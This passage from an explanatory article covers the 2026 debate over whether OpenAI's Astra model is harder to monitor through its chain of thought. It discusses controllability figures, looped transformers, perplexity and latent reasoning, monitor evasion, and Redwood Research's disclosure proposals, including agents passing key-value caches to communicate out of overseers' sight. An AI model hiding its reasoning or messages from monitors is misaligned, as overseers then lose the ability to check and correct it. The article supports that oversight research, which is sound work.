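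One of its measurements is CoT controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its chain of thought. When the chain of thought had 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra on mathematics without written reasoning, and estimated that it could manage problems that take people about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the model's general ability would have suggested only 5 to 9 minutes. The institute had little time for its tests and warned that its 30-minute estimate may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

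The decline is smaller for the monitors that OpenAI uses, which read both the model's actions and its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher at the time, wrote that these still worked reliably. Monitors given only the actions reportedly did better with Astra than with Sol. Korbak also reported no evidence that Astra could evade monitors on tasks it could not do without a chain of thought, which is what the argument from opaque depth predicts.

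OpenAI attributes the decline to causes other than architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three:

- Reasoning models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
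- Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

Korbak found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. It had not risen in earlier models, and research OpenAI published in March 2026 found that such training reduced it. Controllability also rose with no-CoT capability across several generations of models. These findings suggest that something changed in how OpenAI's training affects the chain of thought, but they don't show what.

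*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that growing ability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large for ability to explain all of it. It suggests other possible causes, including recurrent depth, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought, and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models. It adds that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst news if true, since a company can undo a design choice more easily than it can give up making models more capable.

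The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka agrees with OpenAI about the architecture. His *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) traces looped transformers back to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and discusses recent open models that use them. The introduction to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, summarizes his argument. Raschka thinks a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded from this that Sol was harder to interpret. He accepts that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor but sees no evidence that the loops are responsible.

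Raschka's explanation accounts well for shorter reasoning, but less well for why Astra can control the form of its reasoning so much better than Sol can. The comparison with Luna is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had found in tests that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Sol may well be somewhat harder to monitor than Luna, even if nobody complained about it.

A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether some layers run more than once. If the looped model gained much more ability without written reasoning than it gained overall, recurrence would be part of the cause. OpenAI could run this test, but outsiders cannot even switch off Astra's reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't offer that setting publicly.

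OpenAI's November 2026 study, of which Pachocki is a senior author, linked some architectural changes to greater no-CoT capability. OpenAI therefore accepts that architecture can matter. The disagreement is about how much it contributed in Astra, which the published evidence does not settle.

### Perplexity and no-CoT capability

The November study also connects no-CoT capability with perplexity, the standard measure of how well a base model predicts text. If the model gives the *i*-th token of a text the probability p_i, its perplexity over N tokens is

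2^(−(1/N) Σ_i log₂ p_i)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Encoding them takes 1 bit and 3 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

Developers try to lower perplexity in every new base model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, post of 5 December 2026) argues that this reliably increases what the finished models can do without written reasoning, and collects evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. The post concludes that better prediction makes models harder to monitor through their chain of thought, and that architectural changes such as loops can add to the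 effect.

Lower perplexity could plausibly lead to better single-pass reasoning, because text often contains results without the working that led to them. To predict "408" after "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication within a single pass, and pretraining rewards it for learning to do so. The correlation alone does not prove that lower perplexity is the cause, however, because larger models with more training usually improve in both respects. The distinction may not matter much for monitoring, since developers can hardly improve one without the other. Engels and colleagues likewise describe latent reasoning as growing naturally with model size, and point out that recent models increasingly combine several facts in a single pass.

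If this is right, written reasoning could become less informative even if companies agreed never to use recurrent depth. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks chain of thought is too fragile for long-term safety to depend on, and opposes making its legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful method's eventual failure is no reason to break it before anything can replace it. Nanda rejected the idea that interpretability research makes readable reasoning unnecessary, calling chain of thought the best safety tool currently available. The two sides disagree mainly about how long written reasoning will remain useful and how soon other methods will be ready. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a model's activations.

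### Proposals for disclosure

The dispute began with an anonymous source and continued with a single figure that nobody outside OpenAI could check. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) describes what companies could publish instead.

Redwood Research wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their general-purpose models and outside evaluators to verify it. The report should cover every model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes for internal use. That way, outsiders could learn about a new architecture before its developer depends on it. Evaluators could interview employees instead of seeing the designs, and employees would have a way to tell evaluators about false statements. Companies could express depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated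 with the same method, to avoid revealing the exact design.

A depth figure means little unless the company also explains which parts of the model it counts as readable, as DiffusionGemma's two depths show. It also misses some routes for hidden information. Redwood Research gives the example of agents that pass each other parts of their key-value caches, which could let them communicate without text while adding very little depth. The proposal therefore also covers whether agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors.

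Companies could also, or instead, measure how much a new method improves a model's performance without written reasoning, relative to its overall improvement. Suppose earlier models typically gained one point on a no-CoT index for every two points of overall ability. A new design that gained two points on each would stand out. This measure would also detect the effects of training changes that leave depth unchanged, which a report on architecture alone would miss.

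Redwood Research also proposes that companies publish their evidence about monitorability roughly every six months and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check the claims, run their own experiments and report to the public. One kind of experiment gives a model an ordinary task and a forbidden side task, and measures how often a monitor catches the model doing the side task. Investigators should also examine misbehaviour from real use to see whether the model's reasoning mentions both the decision to misbehave and the plan for doing so.

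Finally, companies would publish a policy explaining which architectures they think could greatly increase latent reasoning, what evidence would convince them that such a design is safe to monitor, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They would also disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into these designs.

OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept further losses of monitoring beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes, but it did not name the limit. Four days before Redwood Research's proposal, OpenAI's Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The November study then published some of the evidence Redwood Research had asked for, and draganover wants other leading companies to release their own figures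 on perplexity and no-CoT capability.

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report how well monitors can read their models' reasoning. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already provides for part of this reporting, through a filing to the EU's AI Office.
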